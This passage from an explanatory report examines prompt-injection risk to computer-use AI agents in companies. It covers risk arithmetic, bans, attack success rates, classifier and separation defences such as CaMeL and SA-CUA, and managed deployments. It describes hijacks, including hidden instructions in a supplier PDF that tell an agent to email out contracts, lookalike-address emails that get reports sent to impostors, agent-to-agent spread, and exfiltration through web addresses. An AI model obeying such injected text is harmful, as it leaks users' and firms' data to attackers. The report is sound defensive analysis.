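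A rule about devices can also miss a cloud-based agent, because an employee can give it access to a work account by clicking "allow" on a consent page, without installing anything. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, lists such consent, saved passwords and access keys among the ways personal agents reach company systems. Grad's rule at Massive dealt with this by covering work accounts as well as hardware.

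### A 5% risk for one person and 100 compromises for a firm

Suppose an agent reads 5,000 items a year that strangers could have written, or about 20 every working day. Each item has a 1 in 100,000 chance of compromising the agent. Both numbers are invented. If the items are independent, the owner's chance of at least one compromise in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5,000 ≈ 4.9%

Many people would accept a risk of about 5% a year for an assistant that saves them hours every week. If 2,000 employees of one firm each run the same agent, the firm should expect

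2,000 × 5,000 × 0.00001 = 100

compromises a year, or about two a week. To bring its yearly chance of having any compromise at all down to 5%, the firm would need the chance per item to fall to about 1 in 200 million.

The 100 compromises alone don't show that the firm should refuse, because it also gets the benefit of 2,000 agents. Suppose each agent saves $2,000 worth of time a year. If a compromise costs a private user $10,000, the expected loss is about $500 a year, so the agent is worth having. If a compromise costs the firm $100,000 because the agent opens shared systems, the firm loses about $10 million a year on average to gain $4 million. It would break even at $40,000 per compromise, however many employees it had, so the firm has a reason to be stricter than the individual because each compromise costs it more.

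The chance of compromise per item could be much lower than 1 in 100,000 for ordinary web pages. The web crawl described earlier found about one injection per 78,000 addresses. If 3% of those worked, the chance per page would be about 1 in 2.6 million, and the firm would expect about four compromises a year. But attackers can choose whom they email, and they have more reason to write to a company's payroll department than to a random person, so a company can't assume that its own risk matches the average for the whole web.

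### When the same attack works on everyone

The calculation so far treats compromises as independent. If they were, the yearly total would be between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, and the firm could hire enough people to handle two a week.

Microsoft describes skills as a supply chain for untrusted code and outside text as a supply chain for untrusted instructions, and the two meet in an agent. Employees at one company are likely to share much of both, because colleagues often install the same skills and receive the same mailings. They often use the same model too, and the earlier tests suggest that an attack that works once may keep working, since one malicious checklist took over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 of its runs.

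In the extreme case, an attack compromises either all 2,000 agents or none. If the chance of a successful attack is 5% a year, the firm still expects 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 compromises a year. But on average, 19 years out of 20 will have no compromises, and the other will have 2,000 at once, which is far too many for a team that can investigate two compromised laptops a week. The saleswoman's own risk is 5% whether or not attacks are correlated, so a private user has much less reason to care about the correlation.

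Correlation also makes a successful trial less reassuring. Suppose the firm gives the agent to 50 employees for a year. If compromises are independent, the firm should expect about 2.5 of them and has only about an 8% chance of seeing none. If an attack hits everyone or no one, the firm has a 95% chance of seeing none. It could then extend the agent to everyone even though the trial provided almost no evidence about the risk.

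Agents that message one another can also raise the total. A hijacked agent can send an injection to a colleague's agent from a real employee's account, and in earlier tests, agents fell for attacks in chat messages more often than in public comments. If every two compromises led to one more on average, the firm's 100 would become 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or 200.

One advantage of using the same agent everywhere is that a single fix can protect all 2,000 employees. This works only if the company knows where the agents are and can change them, which isn't the case for agents that employees installed on their own.

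### The case against bans

The main argument against a ban is that it leads to shadow use, meaning employees use tools their employer has not approved. Freestone argues that a ban hides the technology from the company without getting rid of it. OpenClaw saves employees hours of work, so if the company blocks it on managed laptops, they will run it on personal ones connected to the same email and Slack. It can be hard to find even on a managed laptop, because employees can install it without administrator rights and it doesn't report to a central server that network monitoring would flag.

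Surveys show that many employees ignore rules about AI. The software company Zapier polled 1,005 American workers at companies with at least 500 employees. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports that 26% had used a personal device or account to reach tools their employer restricted. Among people who used personal AI accounts for work, 53% preferred their own tools and 39% said getting a tool from their employer was too difficult or slow.

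*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a higher figure, with two-thirds of office workers admitting they secretly use banned AI tools. Both surveys cover AI tools in general, and pasting a paragraph into a forbidden chatbot is much less risky than giving an agent access to a whole session.

A ban has a drawback even when everyone obeys it. Adversa AI mentions a small software company whose OpenClaw agent books three to five sales meetings a week for about $25 a month in model fees. Adversa AI doesn't name the company, and a booked meeting may not lead to a sale, so this is weak evidence of how much other firms lose by refusing agents. But agents do save some people time, and a company that forbids them gives up that time for certain to avoid a loss that might not have happened.

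Approving a tool doesn't by itself prevent leaks. In a survey of 400 British and American security decision-makers for the security company BlackFog, nearly half reported that sensitive information had been exposed through AI. Of those, 77% said a tool their company had approved was involved, according to LBC. Another objection is that companies are restricting the wrong tools, but the survey doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous than forbidden ones, because employees probably use approved tools far more often.

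Others doubt that companies can keep up a ban for long. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls Gartner's advice "a futile attempt" to police a technology that is already everywhere in companies. Javvad Malik of the training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI services behind each browser.

### A ban that leaks can still reduce losses

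A ban doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Let s be the share of would-be users who keep using the agent secretly, and let m be how many times more damage a secret agent does on average than one the company openly tolerates. Compared with tolerating the agent, a ban reduces the expected loss if

s × m < 1

If 26% of would-be users carried on despite the ban, the firm in the example would expect 26 compromises a year instead of 100. The ban would reduce its losses as long as secret use was less than about 3.8 times as damaging as open use. If two-thirds carried on, that limit would fall to 1.5 times, and the ban could easily do more harm than good. These shares come from surveys about all kinds of AI tools, so they only illustrate the calculation. A company would need to know how many of its own staff would run an agent in secret, which is hard to learn by asking them.

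The formula also leaves out the time lost to a ban, and it compares a ban only with leaving the agent unmanaged. If the company offered a safer agent that employees were happy to use, s could fall as well.

A company can influence both numbers. Freestone assumes that a personal laptop can connect to the same email and Slack, but a company can refuse connections from devices it doesn't manage, which limits what an agent used in secret can reach. After a ban, the company can also keep checking its own machines for forbidden software. Freestone himself mentions that the security company CrowdStrike has published tools for finding and removing OpenClaw across a company.

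Some of the Chinese notices told employees who had already installed OpenClaw to report it so that their devices could be checked, while the Meta executive's team risked losing their jobs. A severe penalty probably deters more people from installing the agent, but it also gives those who already have it a good reason to keep quiet, even after something goes wrong.

Companies that allow agents first and plan to restrict them later may never add the restrictions. Nandakumara says organisations intend to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". In his company's survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. A temporary ban at least makes someone ask for access and explain what it is for.

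### Who sells the alternative

Many of the most outspoken people and companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data governance tools, and his article recommends governing the data instead of banning the agent. Adversa AI sells AI security. Illumio, Trellix and BlackFog commissioned surveys that point to problems their products address.

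Companies that warn against unmanaged agents often sell managed ones. Less than four months after Microsoft declared OpenClaw unfit for ordinary workstations, its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced ways to confine agents on Windows and set their limits through Microsoft's management products. Palo Alto Networks, which warned that OpenClaw might cause the next AI security crisis, promotes an AI browser for companies in *Prisma Browser*. OpenClaw's flaws were real, and outside researchers found many of them, so these interests don't make the warnings false. But there is good reason to distrust a survey's headline figure when its sponsor sells the proposed remedy.

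Singapore's government, which doesn't sell an agent, also chose guarded experimentation. In a case study, IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, recommends careful setup and access limited to what the agent needs. The case study draws on the experience of government bodies and companies that had tried OpenClaw. The companies included Microsoft and Tencent, which sell agents, so the advice isn't entirely independent of the market.

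### Agents as such, or only unmanaged ones?

Several organisations that restricted OpenClaw were keen on other AI tools. In June 2026, four months after Naver's OpenClaw notice, Edaily reported that Naver and other Korean companies were expanding their use of Claude. Meta began to tie employees' performance ratings to their use of AI (Mann and Holmes, *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage*). In China, several local governments offered subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw, while state agencies told their own staff not to install it.

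Kakao bars OpenClaw from its internal network and work devices, but Digital Today reports that it lets people connect OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its platform for outside developers. The tools there include Kakao's calendar, maps and gift service. A private user's agent could order the wrong gift through this connection, but Kakao has not given that agent access to its employees' files.

Companies can also change their attitude to outside AI quickly, so the restrictions of early 2026 may not be permanent. In February 2025, Naver and Kakao both had rules against using any external AI services at work, according to The Korea Times. Just 16 months later, Naver adopted Claude.

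Companies can accept the same software once someone manages it. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a version of OpenClaw that runs under its own restricted account, with continuous logs and credentials that expire. The company can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's and withdraw the agent's access, which addresses several of the reasons for refusal.

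Most of this evidence suggests that companies object to agents they can't see or control. But it's weaker evidence about computer-use agents than it seems, because a company that buys Claude may use it only for chat or code. Anthropic's plans for organisations didn't include desktop control in November 2026.

Gartner's advice on browsers is the clearest case of refusing a product because of what it does. Gartner told its clients to block ChatGPT Atlas and Comet even though both came from established companies. It expected that organisations with little tolerance for risk might have to block them for longer, because agents would keep making mistakes. With better logs, such an organisation could see that its agent had booked the wrong flight, but it would still have to pay for the ticket.

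## Which defences reduce the risk, and by how much?

An employer can limit what an agent can access, but how well the agent resists a hijack depends mostly on its developer. The developer can train the model, inspect what it reads and does, ask the user before risky steps, block certain programs, or keep strangers' text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. Most of the published measurements come from Anthropic, which tests its own products. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports prompt-injection results for each surface, while other developers' cards do not.

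### Training the model to ignore injections

During training, Anthropic shows Claude simulated web content that contains prompt injections. Claude earns a reward when it identifies the malicious instructions and refuses to follow them, even if they look official or urgent. This defence adds no extra step or delay when the agent is in use, because the model decides whether to trust a passage while it chooses its next action.

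Defences can also make the model mistake honest content for an attack. If a supplier writes "please send the form to our new address", the agent may wrongly ignore the request and leave the task unfinished. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 makes this mistake less often and disrupts fewer legitimate tasks.

Testers can estimate the effect of training by running the same attack on successive models without other safeguards. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade succeeded in 7.14% of attempts on the graphical interface against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5, both with thinking on. The number of goals it achieved at least once fell from 7 of 14 to 1. Training against injection may not explain the whole improvement, because the two models differ in other ways too.

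A newer model can also be less secure. The same attacker succeeded in only 0.46% of attempts against Opus 4.7, but about fifteen times as often against its successor, Opus 4.8. A company that tested its agent on Opus 4.7 and then accepted the update would have made the agent easier to hijack. Opus 4.8 also did somewhat worse against attacks in coding, though Anthropic argues that it strikes a better balance there between robustness and false alarms.

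A benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes allows a rough comparison between developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards, but tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on this benchmark. The attacks are fixed, so an attacker who adapts to a particular model would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

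### Classifiers on what comes in and what goes out

A classifier is a separate detector that sorts content or actions into acceptable and suspicious. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to inspect incoming material, such as a web page or a screenshot, before Claude acts on it. A probe examines the numbers that the model computes internally while reading the material, rather than the material itself, and is trained to recognise patterns that go with injected instructions. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe can be small and fast. If a probe flags something, the system steers Claude away from following the suspected instructions.

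Some products also offer auto mode, which adds a second classifier to check the agent's outgoing actions. In the earlier hijack, a supplier's PDF contained a paragraph instructing the agent to email out a folder of contracts. The probe could flag that paragraph, and if it didn't, the second classifier could still block the email.

Anthropic has tested its safeguards against different attackers and counted successes in different ways. The results in this table are for models with thinking on, except possibly the first, for which Anthropic doesn't give the setting.

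| Model and surface | Attacker | Unit counted | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Automated, 100 attempts per environment | Injections the model encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Shade, 200 attempts per goal | Goals achieved at least once | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, graphical interface | Shade, 200 attempts per goal | Attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% |
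| Opus 4.8, browser | Attacks by professionals, 10 per environment | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | Shade, 200 attempts per goal | Attempts | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Opus 5, browser, auto mode | Attacks by professionals, 10 per environment | Attempts | 3.70% | 0% |

The 57.1% for Opus 4.6 is the share of goals achieved within 200 tries, while the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 is the share of single tries that succeeded, so the two can't be compared. Shade achieved 11 of the 14 goals (78.6%) without the safeguards and 8 (57.1%) with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The safeguards had a clearer effect on single attempts, whose success rate fell from 17.8% to 9.7%, according to Anthropic. But an attacker with 200 tries could still achieve most of the goals.

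In the Opus 4.8 system card, safeguards helped much more in the browser than on the graphical interface. In the browser, they reduced the number of environments with at least one successful attack from 81 to 5 out of 129. On the graphical interface, Shade achieved 7 of the 14 goals without safeguards and 8 with them, though the eighth was achieved in only one of 200 attempts. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Shade could refine its attacks over 200 attempts, while professional attackers had developed the browser attacks in advance, against Opus 4.7.

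The quality of the classifier also matters a great deal. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, the first version of the safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, which is within the margin of error. The improved version reduced it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.8% with the first version and to 1.9% with the improved version. Anthropic wrote at the time that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk.

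### False alarms, and attacks that look like work

A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also interrupts more honest work. Injections are rare on the web, so even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one honest page in 1,000. At one injection per 78,000 web addresses, the rate in the crawl described earlier, users would see about

78,000 × 0.001 = 78

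false alarms for every real attack. Many of them would look for a way to turn the classifier off.

Anthropic updated its safeguards for Opus 4.6 partly for this reason. The new version produced fifteen times fewer false alarms in real use and added less delay. With standard thinking, it let attacks through in 3 of the browser test's 389 scenarios, compared with 1 for the old version. That difference may be chance, and most users would probably accept it for so many fewer interruptions.

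Classifiers are least likely to catch an attack that looks like ordinary business. Seip and colleagues ran ten attacks they considered hard through Anthropic's computer-use service with its default classifiers on. All ten failed against Opus 5, although with only ten cases the true success rate could be as high as about 31%. Two of the ten succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. In both, an email from an address closely resembling a colleague's asked for a sales report, and the agent sent the report to the impostor.

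This kind of attack could also get past auto mode, because the email contains no strange commands for a probe to detect and sending a report to a colleague is a normal action. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat auto mode's two layers independently. If each layer missed 5% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. But an attack that one layer misses because it looks ordinary is more likely to get past the other as well.

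### Asking the user, and blocking programs

With a confirmation step, the harness pauses before a risky action until the user approves or rejects it, which takes up the user's time. The protection is much weaker if the user approves everything, as the earlier test of OpenAI's Operator showed.

Seip and colleagues call the problem confirmation fatigue, which security researchers have long seen with other warnings. Even a careful user can approve an attack if the prompt shows a false value that looks right. For example, if the agent asks whether to send the sales report to Mike Chen and the address is one letter off, most people would say yes. A better prompt would show that the address isn't in the user's contacts, which a program can check more reliably than a person.

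A list of blocked applications requires even less judgement. The harness checks which program an action would affect and refuses the action if that program is on the list. The check takes almost no time, but the agent can't do any task that needs a blocked program. Anthropic's default block on trading apps, for example, also stops an agent from reading a share price in one.

Blocking an app limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't make the model less likely to obey an injection. The agent may also be able to reach the same service another way, for example by using a broker's website when the broker's app is blocked. A list of permitted sites and programs covers such gaps better, because anything the user forgets to list stays blocked. Anthropic's injection tests for these models don't measure blocked lists or permitted lists separately, so it is hard to estimate how much either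 reduces losses.

### How CaMeL keeps instructions and data apart

All the defences described so far depend on a model, a classifier or a person detecting a problem. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, instead keeps text from strangers away from the model that plans the actions. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two models: a privileged model that can use tools but reads only trusted content, and a quarantined model that reads everything else but can't use tools.

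Suppose a user writes, "Email Anna the delivery date from the supplier's latest message." The privileged model sees only this request and plans every step in advance: fetch the message, get the date from it and send the date to Anna. The quarantined model reads the message and returns the date. If the message also contains an instruction to send the contracts folder, that step isn't in the plan, and the quarantined model can't send anything.

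CaMeL also records where each value came from. If the plan also took Anna's address from the supplier's message, CaMeL would block the email, because an outsider could have chosen the address. An attacker could still supply a false delivery date, because the user asked for whatever date the message contains.

### Why this is harder on a screen

CaMeL's plan works because "fetch the latest message" is a named operation that behaves the same way every time. On a screen, the agent has to find the message and click on it, and where to click depends on the window's layout, the number of new messages and whether a pop-up is in the way. The planner needs a screenshot to choose its next action, but the screenshot may contain the attacker's text.

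CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use, handles this by never showing the planner the screen. The planner still writes its plan in advance and includes questions for the quarantined model, such as where a button is. This keeps injections out of the planner, but the plan often fails when the screen differs from the planner's prediction. In a typical failure that Seip and colleagues observed, the agent kept to a plan to click a link to GitHub that wasn't clickable.

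The answers to the planner's questions can also carry an attack, even if they are very short. Suppose the plan is to check whether an invoice has already been paid, archive it if so, and otherwise pay it. The attacker's email then needs to control only a single yes or no to make the agent pay. With ten such questions, the attacker could choose among

2^10 = 1,024

paths through the plan. The planner wrote every one of them, so the attacker can't add a new kind of action, but some of the paths may do harm if the answers are false.

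Limiting the answer to a certain type, such as a date or an email address, doesn't prevent this either, because an attacker's email address is also a valid email address. CaMeL-CUA can prompt the user to confirm such values, but that brings back the problem of confirmation fatigue.

### SA-CUA: showing the planner only part of the screen

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, from October 2026, presents SA-CUA, a design that lets the planner see the screen with the untrusted parts covered. The user first lists the websites and contacts they trust. Seip and colleagues assume that attackers can write posts, emails and reviews but haven't broken into a trusted site.

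In one example, a user asks the agent to install a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal, and the package's name, termcolor, appears in a forum post. A classifier first checks whether the request is specific enough. This request passes because it describes what the package should do. A request to "follow the instructions on the screen" would go back to the user, because strangers would then be setting the whole task.

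The harness then covers the entire screenshot and uncovers only the regions that its rules mark as trusted, such as the browser's own buttons and the forum's menus. Another model writes these rules in advance from the accessibility tree. It receives each element's type and text length, but not the text itself, so an attacker can't use the text of a post to get the post marked as trusted. Any part of the screen missing from the accessibility tree stays covered, which may prevent the agent from doing its job but doesn't help the attacker.

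The planner can detect a forum post but can't read its text. It requests a package name from the quarantined model, which has access to the full screen. The quarantined model may return only text in the form of a package name, and the planner receives a placeholder instead of the name. The planner can pass the placeholder to the user, but can't yet use it in a command.

Before using the name, the agent has to check it against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the planner's own knowledge, the user's contacts or official documentation. Seip and colleagues call this endorsement. A component that hasn't seen the name in the post works out what it should be, and an ordinary program compares that answer with the post. If they match, the planner gets to see the name. If the attacker has replaced termcolor with the name of a malicious package, they don't match and the agent doesn't install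 the package.

SA-CUA also restricts the agent's actions. The agent can't click or type in an untrusted region, and a program splits each shell command into parts and checks every part. For example, the program can allow a command that installs software but blocks one that deletes the user's bank statement.

### What SA-CUA stopped, and which tasks it lost

Seip and colleagues tested the design on 185 tasks with attacks. They adapted 42 from WASP and 65 from RedTeamCUA, and wrote 78 in which the attacker replaces the true value with a false one. They also used 36 ordinary tasks from OSWorld and 99 from the benchmark for *Untrusted Content Masking*, another separation design. In the attack tests, scripts checked the state of the environment to see whether each attack and each task had succeeded.

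The table shows results with the small open model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. In the first three rows, the first number is the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded at least once in three runs, and the second is the average percentage of user tasks completed. The last two rows give only the completion percentage.

| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from WASP | 4.8 / 81.7 | 0 / 61.1 | 0 / 88.9 |
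| Adapted from RedTeamCUA | 46.2 / 95.4 | 0 / 18.5 | 0 / 86.2 |
| False values | 43.6 / 53.4 | 0 / 18.8 | 0 / 50.9 |
| OSWorld, no attack | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| Masking benchmark, no attack | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

No attack succeeded against either separation design. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, every attack also failed, and SA-CUA again completed far more tasks than CaMeL-CUA. Seip and colleagues ran CaMeL-CUA in their own test setup and note that the results differ from published ones, so its completion rates may be higher elsewhere.

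Compared with the unprotected agent, SA-CUA completed slightly fewer tasks in the tests with attacks but only about half as many in the tests without them. One likely reason is that Seip and colleagues developed the endorsement methods using the attack tasks, so the design suits those tasks especially well. The tests without attacks are probably a better guide to what a customer would lose. Many of their tasks require the agent to act on information it cannot independently verify.

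Much of the lost ability also comes from the rules covering too much. On 160 labelled screens, they covered all of the roughly 6,500 pieces of untrusted free text, but also 62% to 77% of the trusted items, depending on which model wrote the rules. The older masking method covers only what looks untrusted. When the same models labelled pages for that method, 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text stayed visible. That method is meant to use labels from website owners, so these figures show how it performs when models provide the labels instead.

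SA-CUA also costs more to run. In successful runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the unprotected agent. Storing the repeated parts of the input reduced this to 4.2 times. Most of the extra cost came from a long set of standing instructions, which a model trained for this design might not need.

The zero in these tests is stronger evidence of security than a zero for a trained model, because the planner never sees the attacker's text, so rewording an injection doesn't help. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker would look for a region that the rules uncover by mistake, or plant a matching value in a source the agent trusts. For example, Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as a trusted reference because some tasks would otherwise be impossible, but strangers can write there.

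The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, so an attacker can still put false information into its final answer to the user. SA-CUA does not protect secrets either. The agent could disclose confidential information in a public post while carrying out a legitimate request.

### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this statement with Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but added that this result applies only when auto mode is on.

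Even with zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2.8%. The attacks were also probably not designed to beat Opus 5 with auto mode. Opus 4.8 has the same results without safeguards in both system cards, which suggests that Anthropic reused the attacks developed against Opus 4.7. Anthropic was still setting up the public competition in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

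Auto mode seems to account for most of the result. In the same test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The desktop results are less complete, because Anthropic tested Opus 5 there with probes but not with auto mode. Shade achieved only one of the 14 desktop goals, so its average success rate of 0.25% corresponds to about 3.5% of attempts at that goal.

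Earlier attack success rates at or near zero didn't last once the attackers improved. They rose on the graphical interface, as described earlier, and then in coding, where no attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.6. Shade could no longer break Anthropic's newest models, so Gray Swan trained it against older ones. The new version achieved 23 of 40 coding goals against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 15 with them. In the browser, an automated attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 had been close to zero, but the professionals' attacks then succeeded in 81 of 129 environments without safeguards.

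Anthropic warns that fixed tests can create false confidence. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, in which stronger adaptive attacks got past existing defences. A low attack success rate therefore depends on the attackers in the test as well as on the defence.

On the other hand, real attackers seldom have the advantages that Anthropic's tests give them. They usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt increases the chance that someone notices. A company may not need a perfect defence either. The firm with 2,000 agents in the earlier example needed the chance of compromise per item to be about 1 in 200 million. If one item in 78,000 were hostile, it could tolerate one success in about

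200,000,000 / 78,000 ≈ 2,600

attacks. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 7,700 independent attacks without a single success. Anthropic's browser test had 1,290 attempts, and ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. But 7,700 is a realistic number for a larger test, provided its attacks resemble the ones the firm will face. If attackers targeted the firm, more of the items would be hostile and the defence would have to be much better.

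In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied that the research behind the first claim was about users who trick a model directly, not about injections. The reader agreed that current models, which receive everything as one stream of text, may always confuse some of it, but thought that models with a different architecture might not.

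Separation designs avoid part of this problem without requiring a new kind of model. They can guarantee that an injection won't determine the agent's actions, as long as their labels and trusted sources are correct. But they can't ensure that a stranger's claim is true. If a user asks an agent to find and buy a laptop that meets certain conditions, the seller's description is often the only information about whether a laptop meets them. Seip and colleagues' agent can't safely complete that purchase on its own, because it has nothing independent to compare the description with.

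## On what terms do companies let these agents in?

A company that can't rule out a hijack can still limit what a hijacked agent could reach. It runs the agent on a separate machine instead of an employee's laptop, under an account of its own that can access only what the task needs. The company also restricts the network addresses the machine can contact, records each action, and makes sure it can withdraw the agent's access quickly.

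### One supplier record, two arrangements

Suppose a firm keeps its suppliers' details in an old accounting program that has no interface for other software. An attacker posing as a supplier emails the firm a form that contains a new postal address and a hidden instruction. A clerk asks an agent to enter the address in the program, and the agent obeys the hidden instruction.

On the clerk's laptop, the hijacked agent can search the clerk's mail, copy contracts from the shared drive, open the payroll site and send what it finds to any outside address. The firm can stop it by disabling the clerk's account, but then the clerk can't work either.

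In the other arrangement, the firm creates an account that can only read the mailbox where suppliers send their forms and edit supplier records in the accounting program. The agent uses this account on a virtual desktop in a data centre, behind a filter that lets it contact only the mail and accounting servers. The clerk still makes the request, but the agent never enters the clerk's session.

| | Agent on the clerk's laptop | Agent on its own machine |
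|---|---|---|
| Data a hijack can reach | The clerk's mail and files, internal sites, the accounting program | Suppliers' forms and records |
| Where it can send data | Anywhere the clerk can | Only the two permitted servers |
| Name in the log | The clerk | The agent, acting on the clerk's request |
| What remains afterwards | Installed programs, stolen logins, changed records | Changed records |
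| How the firm stops it | Disable the clerk's account or disconnect the laptop | Disable the agent's account |

The right-hand column is accurate only if the firm sets every permission correctly. Even then, the attacker can change supplier records, including the bank accounts that the firm pays.

### How Windows 365 for Agents handles the task

Microsoft sells an arrangement of this kind as Windows 365 for Agents. After a public preview in the United States, it became generally available in the week of 1 June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). The agent uses a Cloud PC, a virtual Windows desktop on Microsoft's servers.

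An administrator first creates a pool of these machines, chooses the system image they start from, and lists the agents that may use them. For the supplier task, the image would contain the old accounting program. Microsoft lets the administrator keep 1 to 200 machines ready in a pool.

Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle* explains what happens next. When the clerk makes the request, the agent's application requests a machine, and the platform reserves one and opens an authenticated channel to it. The agent then takes screenshots, clicks and types as it would on a laptop, but the platform allows only listed commands and protects system processes. A person can watch the screen live and take over the mouse and keyboard. When the agent finishes, the platform resets the machine and returns it to the pool.

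The reset removes any program or saved login that the attacker left on the machine, but it happens only when the session ends, and Microsoft sets no maximum session length. A session continues as long as the agent sends a request at least every 30 minutes, so a hijacked agent could keep a compromised machine for days by sending 48 requests a day. If the firm wants every form to start on a clean machine, its application has to end the session after each form.

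Microsoft gives each agent an account that is separate from any person's and that administrators can disable centrally. The token that proves a session is genuine works only on the machine that received it, according to Microsoft's *Agent authentication model*. An attacker couldn't use a copied token from another computer, which was possible in OpenClaw's one-click attack. Administrators can also revoke access during a session and block machines that no longer meet the company's security rules.

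These descriptions come from the seller, so they explain how the product should work and can't show how often it fails.

### Defaults that can undo the separation

Microsoft says that agents on the isolated machines it rents out "never reuse or impersonate user credentials". But Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview* for developers lists three kinds of session, and the default is tied to a user's identity. To get a session under the agent's own identity, the developer has to supply a second token and ask Microsoft to set up the company's account for it. A company could therefore rent an isolated machine and still run the agent under an employee's identity, with access to whatever that employee's single sign-on opens.

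Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a similar default. According to Microsoft's preview documentation from April 2026, an agent uses its builder's credentials unless the builder chooses otherwise. If the head of accounts builds the supplier agent and shares it with a trainee, the trainee can act on the machine with the head's access.

By default, an agent built this way can also use any website or program. The builder can add a list of permitted ones, but Microsoft warns that the agent can still open other sites, even though it can't act inside them. For example, an agent restricted to microsoft.com and the Edge browser can open Bing from Edge's search bar but can't click anything there. Opening a page may be enough for an attacker to steal text, because the web address can contain the text and the site's owner receives the address.

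A network filter closes this gap by blocking the connection. Microsoft recommends allowing only vetted domains, installing only the programs the task needs, and giving the agent's account only the privileges it needs. A customer may have to buy the filter separately. *Windows 365 for Agents (W365A) Reference*, a guide for financial firms written during the preview, lists network controls for agents under a different Microsoft licence.

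Some of the parts were also less finished than the platform. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* still labelled Cloud PC pools in Copilot Studio a preview feature not meant for production. Agent 365, which administrators use to manage agents' accounts, had gone on sale on 1 May. A week later, Heil's *Microsoft Agent 365* (2026) noted that the product covered only agents acting for a particular user, and that support for agents that run independently was still in preview.

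### Administrators' controls on employees' own machines

Anthropic and OpenAI offer companies a different compromise, in which the agent stays on the employee's computer and an administrator decides who may use it and how. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes separate policies for opening websites in Codex, letting Codex operate them, and letting it control desktop programs. An administrator can set each policy for everyone or for one group, so a firm could allow desktop control for its designers and block it for the accounts department.

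Anthropic's company plans lacked desktop control in mid-November 2026. By 27 November, Anthropic was gradually adding it for organisations whose owner turns it on, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Desktop control works only in the new version of Claude that combines chat with Cowork.

Cowork's other defaults vary in strictness. Cowork is on unless an owner disables it or the organisation has enabled Anthropic's settings for health data. Unless an owner forbids it, employees can switch to a mode that approves actions automatically, though most new tasks on the Enterprise plan start with manual approval. Anthropic is stricter about connectors that can change data in another service, which employees must approve for each task unless an owner allows standing approval.

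One of Anthropic's help pages says that Claude in Chrome is on by default for Enterprise customers who haven't disabled it, but another says that the extension is off by default. Administrators who rely on the default may therefore not get the setting they expect.

An owner can also restrict the network addresses that Cowork contacts, but Anthropic says the restriction doesn't apply to its web search and web fetch tools, to connectors, or to Claude in Chrome. If the clerk's agent has a mail connector, for instance, a list of permitted domains won't stop it from emailing the contracts. The owner has to switch off or restrict each route separately.

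Companies often have several agents on their workstations, each with its own settings. Agentdesktop, an open-source project that the cloud-management company Solo.io announced on 3 September 2026, is meant to manage them together. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Solo.io Pushes Agentic AI Governance to the Desktop with Open-Source agentdesktop*, describes how it lists the AI tools on a machine, handles their credentials, and translates one central policy into the configuration format of each tool, such as Claude Code or Codex. It works alongside the software a company already uses to manage laptops. Solo.io hadn't yet released the code when Vaughan-Nichols wrote, five days after the announcement, so outsiders couldn't check these claims.

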